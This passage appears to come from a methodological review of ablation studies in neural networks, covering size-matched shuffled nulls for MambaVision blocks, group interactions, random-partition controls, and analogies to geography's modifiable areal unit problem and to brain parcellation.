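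In an equivalence test, the researcher presumes that two quantities differ by at least a chosen margin, and accepts them as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside that margin. (This amounts to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.) Kousar and Zia set the margin at 0.10 points in either direction, after a pilot run but before the main experiment. They chose it partly because the null itself is no more precise than this. The results from ten shuffles of a single block typically spanned 0.17 points.

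Averaged over MambaVision-T's 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well inside the margin. The intervals for the two larger models, MambaVision-S and MambaVision-B, were also inside the margin, but the one for MambaVision-B was entirely above zero (+0.016 to +0.058), which suggests a small but real content effect.

Kousar and Zia repeated the test on two image classifiers that use attention without Mamba, because a null that matched every ablation would be useless. Real ablations hurt performance more than their nulls did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small, which works at a single resolution throughout, and by up to 1.0 point in Swin-T, which lowers the resolution in stages as MambaVision does.

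The controls also show that an average near zero across blocks can't establish that each block matches its null. Eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks had significant content effects, but two of these were negative, and the average was only +0.07 points, with a 90% interval that extended just beyond the margin. The block-by-block results are more useful for judging individual blocks. Each MambaVision model had at most two blocks with significant effects, none above 0.33 points.

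### Scaling the content effect by the damage

A fixed margin of 0.10 points is much easier to meet in a model whose blocks do little damage in the first place. The average block cost 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share,

R = √(Σ C² / Σ d²),

where C is a block's content effect, d is the damage from its real ablation, and both sums run over the model's blocks. Before summing, they subtract from each C² the amount that sampling noise would be expected to add. If R is 0, the nulls reproduce the damage of every block. If R is 1, the content effects are as large as the damage itself.

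| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Largest content effect, ignoring sign (points) | R for accuracy | R for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The MambaVision models no longer differ clearly from Swin-T in accuracy. They stand out mainly because removing any single block does little damage. The estimate for MambaVision-B is hardly informative, since its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.46.

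DeiT-Small still appears far more dependent on content, but one layer accounts for much of its high share. Ablating its first layer caused a loss of 1.4 points, while the shuffled null caused a loss of 10.1. Because R squares the content effects, this layer counts as strong evidence of content even though the real ablation did less damage than the null. Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally carry small ones, which Kousar and Zia suggest can be harsh in some networks. Recalculating R from the per-layer results without that layer, and without the small correction for noise, gives about 0.46 instead of 0.91. That is close to the value for MambaVision-S, so the contrast between the two networks is less secure than it appears in the table.

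The last column uses the position of the correct class in the model's ranking of all 1,000 classes. Rank doesn't change if the model merely becomes more or less confident. By this measure, MambaVision-T and MambaVision-S have smaller content shares than either control. In MambaVision-T, however, nearly every block had a significant content effect on the log-probability of the correct class. Since the nulls reproduced the damage to the ranking, Kousar and Zia interpret these effects as changes in confidence.

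### Size and position

Among MambaVision-T's attention blocks, damage rose almost linearly with the length of the perturbation relative to the residual stream (correlation 1.00 for the null and 0.97 for the real ablation). L2B4 received the longest perturbation of any block, which explains much of why its score is the highest.

Length doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of block. At about the same relative length, ablating one attention block lowered the score by 0.58 points, while ablating one Mamba block lowered it by 0.08. The stream seems to be several times more sensitive where the attention blocks are. In every stage of MambaVision, the Mamba blocks come first and the attention blocks last, so the experiment can't show whether the greater sensitivity comes from the type of block or from its position.

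The perturbation's length also depends on what replaces the ablated part. If a block's output is replaced with its output on another random image (resample ablation), the perturbation is the difference between two independent outputs. This difference has twice the variance of one output's deviation from the average, which is the perturbation in mean ablation, so it is typically about √2 times as long. In MambaVision-T, resample ablation did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and less in none, but the two methods ranked the blocks almost identically. The extra length may partly explain why resampling also did more damage than mean ablation in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

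However, controlling for length may remove part of what makes a block important. A block causes a long perturbation because its output varies greatly between inputs, and that variation could contribute to its importance. The content effect compares the direction of the block's contribution with scrambled directions of equal length, so it doesn't measure the block's overall importance.

The close match between real and null damage also depends on the images, and a block that matches its null on clean images may not match it on corrupted ones. Kousar and Zia repeated the test on 10,000 images with four kinds of corruption. No block differed significantly from its null under low contrast, but four or five of the 12 did under JPEG compression, random noise or blur. With random noise, ablating the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than its null, while ablating L2B4 did 4.0 points less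 than its own.

### Groups of blocks and aligned perturbations

Kousar and Zia then ablated all of a model's Mamba blocks at once, or all of its attention blocks at once. The damage was between 3.67 and 8.44 times the sum of the effects of ablating each block separately.

This doesn't yet show that the blocks back each other up, because several perturbations in similar directions can do disproportionate damage whatever they contain. If two perturbations have lengths a and b and the angle between them is θ, their sum has length

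√(a² + b² + 2ab cos θ).

Two perturbations of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they point in the same direction and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Suppose that damage is proportional to the square of the combined length and that each perturbation alone does 1 unit of damage. A perpendicular pair then does 2 units, the sum of the individual damages, while an aligned pair does 4. The aligned pair has a positive additivity gap even though neither block compensates for the other.

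A null that shuffles each block separately destroys this alignment, because two independently shuffled vectors are usually close to perpendicular. Comparing the real group with it would attribute the effect of alignment to content. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null that applies the same shuffle to all blocks of the group within a stage, which leaves the angles between their vectors unchanged.

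| Model | Blocks ablated | Real damage (points) | Aligned null (points) | Real damage ÷ sum of single ablations | Aligned null ÷ sum of single nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | Mamba | 3.90 | 1.80 | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| MambaVision-T | Attention | 20.58 | 7.81 | 6.96 | 2.52 |
| MambaVision-S | Mamba | 3.14 | 1.54 | 4.04 | 1.87 |
| MambaVision-S | Attention | 9.32 | 3.82 | 5.20 | 2.05 |
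| MambaVision-B | Mamba | 2.42 | 0.40 | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| MambaVision-B | Attention | 9.10 | 1.10 | 8.44 | 1.39 |

Alignment matters, since the attention null in MambaVision-T did 4.22 points of damage with separate shuffles and 7.81 in the aligned version. But in all six comparisons, the real ablation did at least twice as much damage as the aligned null, and its damage exceeded the sum of the single effects by a much larger factor.

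The likely reason is that blocks of the same type back each other up. The group null doesn't remove that backup, because every block's normal output stays in the stream. This would explain why a block's content has little effect on its own score but a large effect on the group's score.

Part of the excess may still come from the size of the final disturbance. The nulls matched each perturbation where it entered, but the real group ablations pushed the stream further from its normal state by the end of the network. In MambaVision-T, the relative displacement was 0.37 for the Mamba group and 0.47 for the attention group, compared with 0.25 and 0.29 for the aligned nulls. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the network amplifying the loss of content. If accuracy falls steeply beyond a certain displacement, the larger displacement could account for much of the extra damage. One could test this by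 enlarging the null until its final displacement matched that of the real ablation and seeing how much of the extra damage remained.

For pairs of blocks, alignment explains most of the effect. Kousar and Zia ablated all 66 pairs in MambaVision-T and found significant interactions in nine, none of which mixed Mamba with attention. In all nine, ablating both blocks together did more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. For the four attention pairs with the strongest interactions, this excess was 0.49 to 2.16 points. Nulls with separate shuffles had almost no excess, so the blocks in all four pairs seemed to back each other up. Nulls with a shared shuffle had an excess of 0.40 to 1.32 points, and only the strongest pair significantly exceeded its null, by 0.84 points.

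A researcher who used only separate shuffles would therefore have reported backup in three pairs where a matched control gives little evidence of it. Kousar and Zia conclude that the natural unit of attribution in this model is a group of blocks of the same type. Their data support using such groups over single blocks or pairs. But in MambaVision-T they tested pairs and all six blocks of a type, with no groups of three to five, so the right group size remains unknown.

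### A protocol for block ablation

Kousar and Zia turn these results into eight steps:

1. Calculate the average outputs from the same kind of input as the test, and recalculate them when the resolution or the type of input changes.
2. Ablate each block and compare it with the intact model on the same images.
3. Run a size-matched null with several shuffles, then a second kind of null. Report the content effect with a confidence interval, and correct for the number of blocks.
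4. Compare damage with the size of the perturbation to find out whether a position is fragile.
5. Average over blocks and test for equivalence against a margin chosen in advance. Also scale the content effects by the damage.
6. Report accuracy, log-probability and the rank of the correct class, and treat disagreement among them as a change in confidence.
7. Ablate groups and neighbouring pairs, and compare them with nulls that keep the perturbations aligned.
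8. To test a mechanism inside the blocks, disable it in all of them together, and check the method on a task that is known to need the mechanism.

Several of these steps changed a result in the paper. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images to 384 pixels, the content effect was almost exactly zero with the old averages and +0.23 points with new ones. The first block of Swin-T seemed to have a content effect of +1.65 with a single shuffle, but the estimate was +0.32 with ten.

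The last step concerns selection, which lets a Mamba block adjust its running summary to the current input. Disabling selection in one block of MambaVision-T lowered the score by at most 0.23 points, which makes selection look almost irrelevant. Disabling it in all six blocks lowered the score by 1.14 points, 1.54 times the sum of the separate effects. Kousar and Zia confirmed that their method works on a small Mamba language model, which lost its ability to copy a repeated sequence when they applied it.

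Under the protocol, L2B4's nulls do at least as much damage as its ablation, and its contribution becomes visible only when the other attention blocks are missing too. In an ordinary ablation study, L2B4 would instead rank as the most important block in the model.

Kousar and Zia compared only whole blocks, but the same control could work at finer levels. Ablating one neuron also adds a vector to the residual stream, and a researcher could shuffle that vector's coordinates. Every neuron, head, block or circuit would then have a null of the same magnitude as its real ablation, which a random control with the same number of components doesn't guarantee. The method would not help with scores below the measurement floor, as most of Mishra's single-neuron scores were, because noise would hide any difference between the real ablation and its null.

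### How merging reduces concentration

The number of components affects comparisons even when all ablation effects add up exactly. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons whose importance scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that many are small and a few are large. The top-scoring tenth of the neurons accounts for 33% of the total importance.

Two common measures summarise this kind of inequality. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between the scores of two different components, ignoring its sign, divided by twice the average score. It is 0 if all scores are equal and 1 if a single component has the whole total. The effective number of components is

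(Σ s)² / Σ s²,

where s is a component's score. If 20 components share the importance equally and the rest have none, the effective number is 20.

For the 1,000 neurons, the Gini coefficient is about 0.5 and the effective number about 500. Merging the neurons at random into larger blocks gives these results:

| Neurons per block | Number of blocks | Gini coefficient | Effective number | Effective number ÷ number of blocks | Share of importance in the top tenth |
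|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 500 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.18 | 91 | 91% | 16% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.06 | 9.9 | 99% | 12% |

With ten blocks, almost all of the concentration disappears, although the neurons and their scores are the same. Each block contains a similar mix of large and small scores, so the blocks' totals are nearly equal.

The Gini coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.06, which suggests that importance is more evenly spread, but the effective number also falls, from 500 to 9.9, which could suggest the opposite. The effective number can't exceed the number of components, so comparing it between two levels requires dividing it by that number first.

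The size of the change follows from a simple rule. Let c be the standard deviation of the neurons' scores divided by their average. If a researcher merges the neurons at random in blocks of k, the same ratio for the blocks is about c/√k, and the effective number as a share of the number of blocks is about

1 / (1 + c²/k).

The exponential distribution has c = 1, so blocks of 100 remove nearly all of the inequality. When importance is more concentrated, it takes larger blocks to even it out. If one neuron holds all the importance, one block will also hold all of it, and the Gini coefficient stays at 1 however the neurons are grouped.

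Concentration also depends on how the neurons are merged. If the 100 highest-scoring neurons form one block, the next 100 another, and so on, the top block still holds 33% of the total and the effective number of blocks is about 5 out of 10. Heads and layers aren't random collections of neurons, so their concentration may fall anywhere between the results of random and sorted merging. A low Gini coefficient for large components is informative only if it differs from the value expected when the same units are merged at random, which can be estimated from repeated random partitions.

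Measurement noise can make importance look concentrated at the fine level. Suppose all 1,000 neurons are equally important, with a true score of 1, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Then c is again 1 and the effective number is again about 500, even though the neurons don't differ in importance. Merging the neurons would make this apparent difference vanish, just as it does with real differences. Scores can also fall below zero, either because of noise or because removing a neuron improves the model. With enough negative scores, the average can approach zero and the Gini coefficient can rise far above 1, so neither the effective number nor the Gini coefficient has its usual meaning.

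### Does dividing by size solve the problem?

A simple way to correct for size is to divide each component's score by its number of neurons. If the neurons' effects add, this gives their average score, and a block of 3,072 neurons no longer outranks a block of 100 merely because it is larger.

Even then, the correction applies only to the average. Dividing the scores of all ten blocks in the example by 100 leaves their Gini coefficient at 0.06, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the inequality among them. When blocks differ in size, small ones tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking by chance, because the standard deviation of a random block's average score is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of neurons in the block.

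If effects don't add, dividing by size can't correct even the average. In the toy layer, neurons 1 and 2 each score 0, but the pair scores 4, or 2 per neuron. Two overlapping neurons that each score 3 alone and also score 3 together have a score of only 1.5 per neuron when merged. The attention blocks in MambaVision-T show the same problem. Ablating all six together does 3.43 points of damage per block, while ablating them one at a time does an average of 0.49. The ratio between these figures is 6.96, the same as the ratio between the group's damage and the sum of the single effects, because both are divided by six.

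Dividing by size therefore assumes additivity, which is usually what researchers compare levels to test. A researcher can check this assumption by measuring the additivity gap for a sample of components. If the gap is large, a size-matched null is a better control, because the researcher measures its damage by running the network instead of assuming how damage grows with size.

### Maps and brain regions

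Geographers have dealt with a similar problem for decades because statistics about places depend on where the boundaries lie. Wong (2004) recounts in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* that Gehlke and Biehl noticed aspects of it in 1934, and that Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979 after systematically testing how correlations vary with the boundaries. In one experiment, Openshaw measured the correlation between the Republican vote and the share of older residents using Iowa's 99 counties, and examined how it changed as he redrew the areas. Citing Openshaw's 1984 monograph and other work, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) write in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* that nobody can predict how a given change in boundaries will affect the relationship between variables.

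Geographers divide the problem into scale and zoning. In UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, an entry in a reference work on geographic information science, a change of scale nests small areas inside larger ones, while a change of zoning moves the boundaries but keeps the number of areas the same. Varying one while holding the other fixed shows which of them affects a result. In a neural network, the corresponding tests are to split existing components into smaller ones, or to compare different partitions with the same number of components.

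Neuroscientists also have to choose how finely to divide the brain when they describe it as a network of connected regions. In *Network scaling effects in graph analytic studies of human resting-state fMRI data*, Fornito, Zalesky and Bullmore (2010) analysed brain activity in 30 volunteers, dividing the brain in seven ways, from 84 to 4,320 regions. They reached the same broad conclusion at every resolution about whether the brain is a "small world", a network with tight local clusters but short paths between distant regions. However, the values of the network measures and the differences between individuals varied considerably with the resolution.

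In networks of the brain's anatomical connections, a measure of small-worldness was 1.9 with a standard atlas of about 100 regions and 53.6 with 4,000 random regions. Different divisions with the same number of regions gave consistent results. Neuroscientists therefore either match the number of regions when they compare studies or repeat an analysis at several resolutions.

Lacy and Robinson (2020), in *Effects of parcellation and threshold on brain connectivity measures*, showed that a simple null model in which connections depend on distance can reproduce how published measurements change when the brain is divided more finely. They also showed that a network of brain regions can look like a small world even if the network of individual neurons isn't one. Findings that agree between 84 and 4,320 regions may therefore not hold at the much finer level of neurons.

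## What can repeated random partitions show?

A researcher can test a neural network for the zoning effects that geographers study by cutting each layer into random blocks, scoring the blocks by ablation, and repeating this with new random cuts. The number and sizes of the blocks stay the same, so any difference between the results comes from where the boundaries fall or from noise.

Repeated random partitions help answer two questions. The first is whether a conclusion holds under a different division of the same fineness. If a study finds that a tenth of a layer's blocks hold half of its importance, a tenth of the blocks in another grouping of the same neurons might have held only a third of it. The second question is whether a natural division, such as attention heads, is more informative than arbitrary blocks of the same size.

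### The procedure

1. Choose the units, coverage, replacement value, damage measure and data, and keep them fixed. Zeros and dataset means are the simplest replacements, since regrouping the units doesn't change them.
2. In each layer, shuffle the list of units and cut it into blocks of the same sizes as in the division of interest. Repeat this to get, say, 200 partitions.
3. Ablate every block in every partition and score it separately on two halves of the data.
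4. For each partition, calculate the quantity that the conclusion is about, such as the Gini coefficient or the specificity gap.
5. Estimate how much of the variation in this quantity comes from the partitions and how much from the data.
6. Calculate the same quantity for the division of interest and see where it falls among the random partitions.

Shuffling within layers matters because some layers are more sensitive than others. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) picked the five heads in GPT-2 small that scored highest on a copying task, four of which were in the first two layers. On new prompts, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn from the whole model and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The choice of control made little difference here, but it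 could change the conclusion if the effect were smaller.

The sum of the block scores is worth recording in any study. If the units' effects add, this sum is the same for every partition, so variation beyond noise is evidence of interactions. In the toy layer of eight neurons, the sum is 6 for the 15 pairings that put neurons 1 and 2 together, and it is 2 for the other 90.

Comparing sums between partitions with the same number of blocks also cancels any shared measurement error, because the error shifts every sum equally. Such an error may have affected Mishra's comparison of groups with single neurons.

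### Separating the partitions from the data

Two partitions can have different Gini coefficients because they group the neurons differently or because the scores are noisy. Scoring each block separately on two halves of the data helps separate these causes. If a partition's Gini coefficient is unusually high because of how it groups the neurons, it should be high on both halves, while sampling noise should differ between them. The covariance between the two halves' Gini coefficients across partitions therefore estimates the variance due to the partitions alone.

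Suppose the share of importance in the top tenth of blocks has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across partitions on each half of the data, and the correlation between the halves is 0.25. A quarter of the variance then comes from the partitions, equivalent to a standard deviation of 2 points. The rest is noise, which more data would reduce but more partitions would not.

Noise can make importance look more concentrated than it is, but the comparison with a natural division can still be fair if the natural and random blocks are equally noisy. They probably are if they have the same sizes and the researcher scores them on the same text. But if both halves of the data come from one dataset, the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

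### How many random draws are enough?

If k of B random partitions match or exceed the division of interest, Huang's formula for the p-value applies:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 1,000 random partitions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. With 19 it is 0.05, and with five it is 0.17.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tended to attend to the same inputs, ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of heads. In four tests on two language models of about a billion parameters each, ablating the group raised the loss more than ablating any of the five random sets. One such result is weak evidence, because a group no different from the random sets would rank first one time in six. If the tests are independent, four such results would occur by chance only about once in 1,300 attempts.

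Xu mainly reports z-scores, which divide the group's distance from the average control by the controls' standard deviation. Five controls give a poor estimate of that standard deviation. In OLMo 1B, the selected group raised the loss by 1.56 more than the average control on ordinary text, and by 1.25 more on a synthetic copying task. The z-scores for these similar effects were 36.4 and 1.8, because the controls' standard deviation was 0.04 on ordinary text and 0.69 on copying. Xu points out that the 36.4 partly reflects how similar the controls were. The choice of layers may also have contributed to the difference in z-scores. The controls for copying came from the same layer as the group, while those for ordinary text apparently came from anywhere in the model, although the group was confined to the first two layers.

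Separate controls are hard to find when a group fills much of its layers. In one of Xu's tests on Pythia 1B, the group had 25 of the 56 heads in seven layers. If the five controls, each with 25 heads, came from the remaining 31, any two shared at least 19 heads, so they were far from independent. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, ablated as many as 512 heads, including most of the heads in some late layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a separate control set of equal size, so the controls had to overlap with the selected heads. Random partitions avoid this problem because they reassign all the units, including those in the components under test.

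A researcher also has to compare a partition with random ones on a quantity that matches the conclusion. Xu split 2,000 texts by how they were routed in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP "experts". In one of the resulting sets, the groups of heads matched known types of head better than in any of ten random splits. But ablating a group of 22 heads from that set lowered the loss, which means the model predicted the text better without heads that had stood out from the random splits in how they attended.

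### A shuffled-head control

Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers. The model joins these outputs into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads. Before this multiplication, a shuffled-head control would randomly divide the 768 numbers into 12 blocks of 64 and ablate each block as if it were a head. A typical block would contain about five numbers from each head.

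Since the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary, a researcher should also rotate them at random before each shuffle and undo the rotation in the output projection. With zero or mean ablation, the rotation changes the shuffled blocks but not the scores of the real heads. The control then doesn't depend on the coordinates that training produced.

Two comparisons would be informative:

- **The spread of the scores.** If important coordinates tend to belong to the same heads, the head scores will be more unequal than the shuffled ones. This can happen even if all effects add, because a block with five coordinates from every head averages out the differences between heads. A greater spread would support using heads to locate importance, but it wouldn't show that a head's coordinates depend on one another.
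- **The sum of the scores.** A difference here requires interactions. If the heads' scores have a higher sum than the shuffled blocks' scores, backup is stronger, or overlap weaker, among coordinates of the same head than among coordinates of different heads.

The shuffled blocks have as many coordinates as the heads, but ablating them may change the residual stream by a different amount. If the coordinates of one head tend to push the stream in similar directions, ablating the head will change the stream more than ablating a shuffled block. The size-matched nulls that Kousar and Zia used for whole blocks would help separate this effect from other effects.

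No published study appears to have run this control. The closest result comes from a programming error that Huang found while checking existing ablation code. The code zeroed 64 numbers after the output projection instead of before it. By then each number could contain contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed an arbitrary slice of the layer's output. The scores of these slices had a correlation of only 0.057 with the scores of the real heads, and the two top-five lists had no entries in common.

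This is a good reason to check where an ablation takes place, but it is weak evidence about whether heads are better units than arbitrary slices. The third slice has no special connection with the third head, so the correlation could be near zero whether heads are good units or bad ones. It would be more useful to know whether ablating the highest-scoring heads does more damage than ablating the highest-scoring slices.

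Huang's 1,000 random sets of heads don't answer the question either. Each set's score is the average of its heads' individual scores, not the result of ablating them together, so it doesn't include interactions between heads. The ranking of heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the top five heads on one half were almost certain to beat random sets on the other.

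The control should take little compute in a small model. Huang's main experiment involved several hundred single-head ablations and took 199 seconds on one processor. At that speed, 200 shuffled partitions of GPT-2 small, or 28,800 ablations, would take a few hours.

### What does an average over blocks measure?

Random blocks have no identity from one partition to the next, so one can't ask whether "block 7" is always important. One can ask about a single unit by averaging the scores of all the blocks that have contained it. In a random partition, unit i shares its block of size b with a random set R of b − 1 other units. Its average block score therefore estimates

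average of v(R) + average of [v(R with i) − v(R)].

The first term is a baseline, the damage from ablating b − 1 random units other than unit i. In a large layer, it is nearly the same for every unit. The second term is the extra damage from ablating unit i along with b − 1 random units.

In the toy layer, neuron 1 adds 4 to the damage if neuron 2 is also in the block and nothing otherwise, while neuron 3 always adds 2:

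| Block size | Average extra damage from neuron 1 | Average extra damage from neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Average over all sizes from 1 to 8 | 2 | 2 |

The last row gives the Shapley values. A study that uses one block size estimates the effect at that size only. Neuron 3 looks much more important than neuron 1 with pairs, but half as important with blocks of eight.

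Averaging over blocks may also estimate the effects of single neurons better than ablating them one at a time. Mishra's single-neuron reliability of 0.059 implies that the variance of the noise was about 16 times that of the real effects. With blocks of 100, a neuron's average also includes the effects of the 99 other neurons in each block. Under the assumptions of the Spearman–Brown formula, the unwanted variance after R partitions is (99 + 16)/R times the variance of the real effects, so 115 partitions would give a reliability of about 0.5.

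This would take about 10,000 ablations per layer in Mishra's model, compared with 8,960 for ablating each neuron once. The improvement comes from including each neuron in 115 ablations instead of one. The improvement would be smaller if the noise grows with the number of neurons ablated. Checking reliability would also require different partitions for the two halves of the data. Otherwise each neuron would be ablated with the same other neurons in both halves, and the two estimates would agree partly for that reason.

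### How often does a partition test a given pair?

A block of size b has b − 1 places for a given unit's companions, and each of the other n − 1 units is equally likely to fill them. Two given units therefore share a block with probability

(b − 1)/(n − 1).

The chance that R partitions never put them together is one minus this probability, raised to the power R.

| Units and block size | Chance that a given pair shares a block | Partitions for a 95% chance of testing it |
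|---|---|---|
| Toy layer: 8 neurons, blocks of 2 | 14% | 20 |
| GPT-2 small attention layer: 768 coordinates, blocks of 64 | 8.2% | 35 |
| Mishra's model, one MLP layer: 8,960 neurons, blocks of 100 | 1.1% | 270 |
| The same layer, blocks of 10 | 0.1% | 2,980 |

With blocks of 100 neurons, testing 270 partitions takes about 24,000 ablations in a single layer. A researcher who already suspects that a particular pair interacts can test it with three ablations, one for each neuron and one for both. For three interacting neurons, the chance that all of them share a block in a given partition falls to about 0.012%, and it takes about 25,000 partitions to have a 95% chance of this happening at least once.

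Random partitions can screen the pairs with fewer ablations. With about 1,600 partitions, or 140,000 ablations, nearly every one of the layer's 40 million pairs would fall in the same group at least once. But each pair's interaction would be mixed with the effects of 98 other neurons, so only a strong interaction would stand out.

Averages over partitions can hide strong but rare backup. Suppose the layer contains one pair with an interaction of 4. This adds 4 to the sum of the block scores in about one partition in 90, and only 0.044 on average. Four hundred separate pairs with an interaction of 0.01 each would raise the average by the same amount, but they would cause small increases in almost every partition instead of rare large jumps. A study should therefore report the highest block scores and sums as well as the averages, and repeat the ablations behind any outlier.

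Shuffling within layers also never puts units from different layers in the same block, so it cannot reveal a backup head in a later layer than the head it replaces, however many partitions are drawn. One alternative is to build blocks that span several layers and take the same number of units from each layer every time.

### Clusters of neurons in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison between meaningful and random groups of neurons to find out whether ordinary image classifiers contain groups that specialise in part of the task. They clustered neurons that had strong connections or correlated activations, split the clusters by layer, and ablated each piece. For each piece, they also ablated 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and ranked the piece among them.

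To combine the ranks, they turned each one into a number p between 0 and 1, with low values for clusters that did more damage than most random groups, and calculated

−(1/n) Σ log p

over the network's n clusters. This Fisher statistic is 0.98 on average if clusters rank no differently from random groups. It was higher, between 1.10 and 2.54, in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method. The networks therefore had more highly important clusters than one would expect by chance.

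For each cluster, Hod and colleagues also calculated 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from ablating the cluster and μ is the average damage from ablating its random groups. The average of this ratio was below 1 in 13 of the 20 combinations, which suggests that a typical cluster was less important than a random group.

Unequal clusters can produce both results. Suppose half of a network's clusters do twice as much damage as random groups and the other half do none. The average damage is then the same as for random groups, but the average ratio is 0.67, because the formula gives 1.33 to the important clusters and 0 to the rest. If the important clusters also rank above all 19 random groups and the others rank above none, the Fisher statistic is 1.86. Clustering could create this inequality without any interaction between the neurons, merely by putting important neurons together and unimportant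 ones together, as in the sorted blocks that kept their concentration after merging.

The clusters showed little specialisation by class. Hod and colleagues measured how much a cluster's damage varied between classes of image, such as the ten digits. In most cases it varied no more than for random groups, and often less. The clusters did seem to respond to common visual features, because the researchers could usually construct an image that excited a whole cluster more strongly than similar images excited random groups. Whether the clusters appeared specialised therefore depended on the measure, even with the same clusters and controls.

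Random groups can also reveal a fault in a theoretical null hypothesis. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied Switch Transformer, a language model whose designers had divided the MLP neurons in each layer into 16 experts. The study looked for neurons whose activity predicted a particular word sense, fact or task, and tested whether these neurons were concentrated in certain experts. The null hypothesis was that the neurons for each function were scattered across the experts independently at random.

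| Network and division | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Trained, random groups | 0.226 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Trained, real experts | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.219 |

Each number is the proportion of cases that showed significant concentration. If the null hypothesis described random groups correctly, training should make no difference to the first two rows. The probable explanation for the difference is that some neurons in the trained network predict many word senses at once. A random group that happens to include several of these neurons appears to specialise in all of those senses, and the formula treats each sense as separate evidence even though the same neurons are responsible.

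The random groups are therefore a better baseline than the formula. The experts' advantage over them is large for tasks and modest for word senses. These figures describe which neurons carry information about a function, and ablation could give different results. Zhang and colleagues found that disrupting 3% of the experts, chosen by function, brought performance close to random guessing. Disrupting the same number of neurons, chosen individually for that function, did less damage. This could be because neurons in the same expert compensate for one another, or because the neurons were ranked by how well they predict the function, and a neuron that predicts a function well need not be important for performing it.

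### Random and searched partitions of language models

*When Do Transformer Components Compose?* (Ren, Lee and Kondor, 2026) tested random partitions in the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. It scored groups of components by a utility gap instead of ablation. This gap seems to be the quantity that *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) calls the welfare gap.

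In that framework, each part i of a model has its own probability distribution Pᵢ over the possible next tokens. The model's prediction P is a weighted geometric average of these distributions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lee, Kondor and Ngo treat log Pᵢ as the part's utility for each token, and define

gap = (average of log Pᵢ under P) − (average of log Pᵢ under Pᵢ).

The gap is positive if the model's combined prediction puts more probability on the tokens that part i scores highly than part i's own prediction does.

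Suppose a model has two parts with equal weight, and both give the word "the" a probability of 50%. The first part spreads 49% evenly over ten nouns and 1% evenly over ten verbs, and the second does the reverse. The combined prediction gives "the" 78%, and each part has a gap of +0.27. If there is only one noun and one verb instead of ten of each, the combined prediction still gives "the" 78%, but each part's gap is −0.38. The gap is negative because the combined prediction removes most of the probability from a single word that was almost as likely as "the" in that part's prediction.

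If "the" is correct, removing the first part and leaving only the second part's prediction lowers the probability of "the" from 78% to 50% in both versions. The loss rises by 0.45 each time, but the utility gap is positive in one version and negative in the other. Unlike an ablation score, the utility gap measures agreement between a part and the whole, regardless of which answer is correct.

Ren and colleagues call a partition feasible if no group in it has a negative gap. They drew random partitions in three ways, one of which matched the sizes of the groups. Among these, feasible partitions were common in Llama, rare in Pythia and absent in Gemma. They also searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising partitions. It found a feasible partition in all but one of the settings they tried with trained models.

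Random sampling alone would therefore have suggested that feasible partitions barely exist in some models, while a search finds them in almost every case. These results are compatible because, if none of 1,000 random partitions is feasible, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, and there are so many possible partitions that even a tiny share includes a great many feasible ones.

Feasibility also depends on the number of groups, because a partition fails if any group has a negative gap. If each group independently had a 90% chance of passing, 66% of partitions into four groups would be feasible, but only 19% of partitions into 16. Comparing the feasibility of coarse and fine partitions would therefore require a correction for the number of groups.

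A search through many partitions might succeed by chance even in a network with no structure. To check this, Ren and colleagues scrambled the models' parameters while preserving the standard deviation of each weight matrix or other parameter array. The rate of feasible partitions then collapsed for both the random draws and the search. The gap must therefore reflect something the models learned. But scrambling also destroys a model's ability to predict text, so this control can't show that one division of a trained model is better than another. In Llama, where many random partitions were feasible, passing the test is weak evidence for any particular division.

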